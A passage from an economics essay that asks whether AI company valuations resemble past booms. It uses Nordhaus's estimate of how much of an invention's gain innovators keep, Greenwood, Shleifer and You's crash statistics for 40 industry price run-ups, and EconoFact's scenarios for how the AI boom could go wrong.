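| 7% | 5% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% |

Nordhaus's average covers inventions that anybody could copy as well as those with strong patents. A few AI developers might keep more than the average, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. They might keep less if cheaper models stay only slightly behind.

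To justify Anthropic's IPO price and OpenAI's target valuation, the two companies would together need about $1.2 trillion of revenue in 2036, or $360 billion of profit at a 30% margin. If AI raises productivity as much as Aghion and Bunel expect, the gain would be worth roughly $13 trillion a year worldwide, and that profit would be under 3% of it. Adding Nvidia's present profit of about $260 billion a year brings the share to just under 5%. This is more than twice Nordhaus's average, but his figure leaves out the ordinary return on capital, so the real difference is smaller. On Acemoglu's estimate of the gain, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would need to keep about 27%.

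If innovators keep so little, companies will spend less on research than would be best for everyone. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, suggests that manias may partly make up for this by flooding new technologies with money, though many investors lose it. The money may still go to the wrong projects, as it did in the railway mania of the 1860s.

### Forty sharp rises in share prices

Booms usually become famous by ending badly, so these well-known cases are a biased sample. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) avoids this bias in responding to Eugene Fama's complaint that nobody can identify a bubble in advance. It covers every US industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points, which gives 40 cases.

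In 21 of the 40, prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years, which Greenwood and colleagues define as a crash. They repeated the search in 31 other countries.

| Rise over two years, in total and relative to the market | Crashes, United States | Crashes, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry, any two years | 14% | 24% |
| 50% or more | 20% | 36% |
| 100% or more | 53% | 50% |
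| 150% or more | 80% | 67% |

Fama was still right about average returns. In the two years after the US industries' share prices doubled, their shares returned about 0% on average, much the same as the market. The industries that crashed lost 42%, and the others gained 46%. Health company shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years.

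An investor who correctly predicted a crash still had trouble making money from it. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices peaked on average about six months after the industry first met the test, having risen another 30% by then. Anyone who bet against the shares straight away would have lost heavily before prices fell.

Crashes were also more likely when share prices were becoming more volatile, when companies were issuing a lot of new shares, when young companies were doing better than old ones and when the rise had been concentrated in a short period. Heavy trading did not help to predict a crash, because it was common whether or not one followed. The sample is effectively smaller than 40 cases, because four were parts of the technology boom of the late 1990s and another four belonged to the boom of 1929.

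AI shows some of these signs. Anthropic's IPO was the largest ever, and its share price has swung wildly. Nvidia's fall this autumn would count as a crash if a whole industry had fallen as far, but the Nasdaq's fall was too small to count as one.

### Direction, timing and payment

A share price reflects investors' guesses about whether a technology will matter, when it will, and how much of the benefit the company will keep. Railway investors were right that the technology would matter but badly overestimated how much of the benefit the companies would keep. Investors in the 1920s could already see the productivity gains and still lost money. High valuations are therefore some evidence that a technology is important, weaker evidence of when the gains will come, and very weak evidence that the companies will collect them.

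EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) uses earlier booms to describe three ways this one could go wrong. The technology could do less than people hoped, or take longer. It could succeed without its makers profiting from it. Or AI as a whole could do well while most AI companies lose out to a few winners. EconoFact noted in December 2025 that income from AI software was still quite limited. Anthropic's revenue has since grown about twelvefold, so the first outcome looks less likely than it did. That growth is much weaker evidence against the second, because OpenAI still makes large losses.

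Comparing AI with railways, electricity and the internet also creates a bias in the other direction, because those technologies all succeeded. Suppose investors get excited about ten technologies and four transform the economy. Someone who studies only those four will conclude that transformation always follows a boom, when the true rate is 40%. Even successful technologies can be short-lived. EconoFact gives the example of canals, which railways made redundant within decades.

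Greenwood and colleagues include forgotten booms in their data, but their industries include coal and precious metals, where there was no new technology to succeed or fail. Their figures give the odds of a crash, not the odds that an exciting technology turns out to matter. Whether AI will matter is partly settled, because customers paid Anthropic and OpenAI $27 billion last quarter, and a technology that does not work rarely earns that much. The famous examples are a less reliable guide to how large AI's gains will be, since people remember them because their gains were so large.
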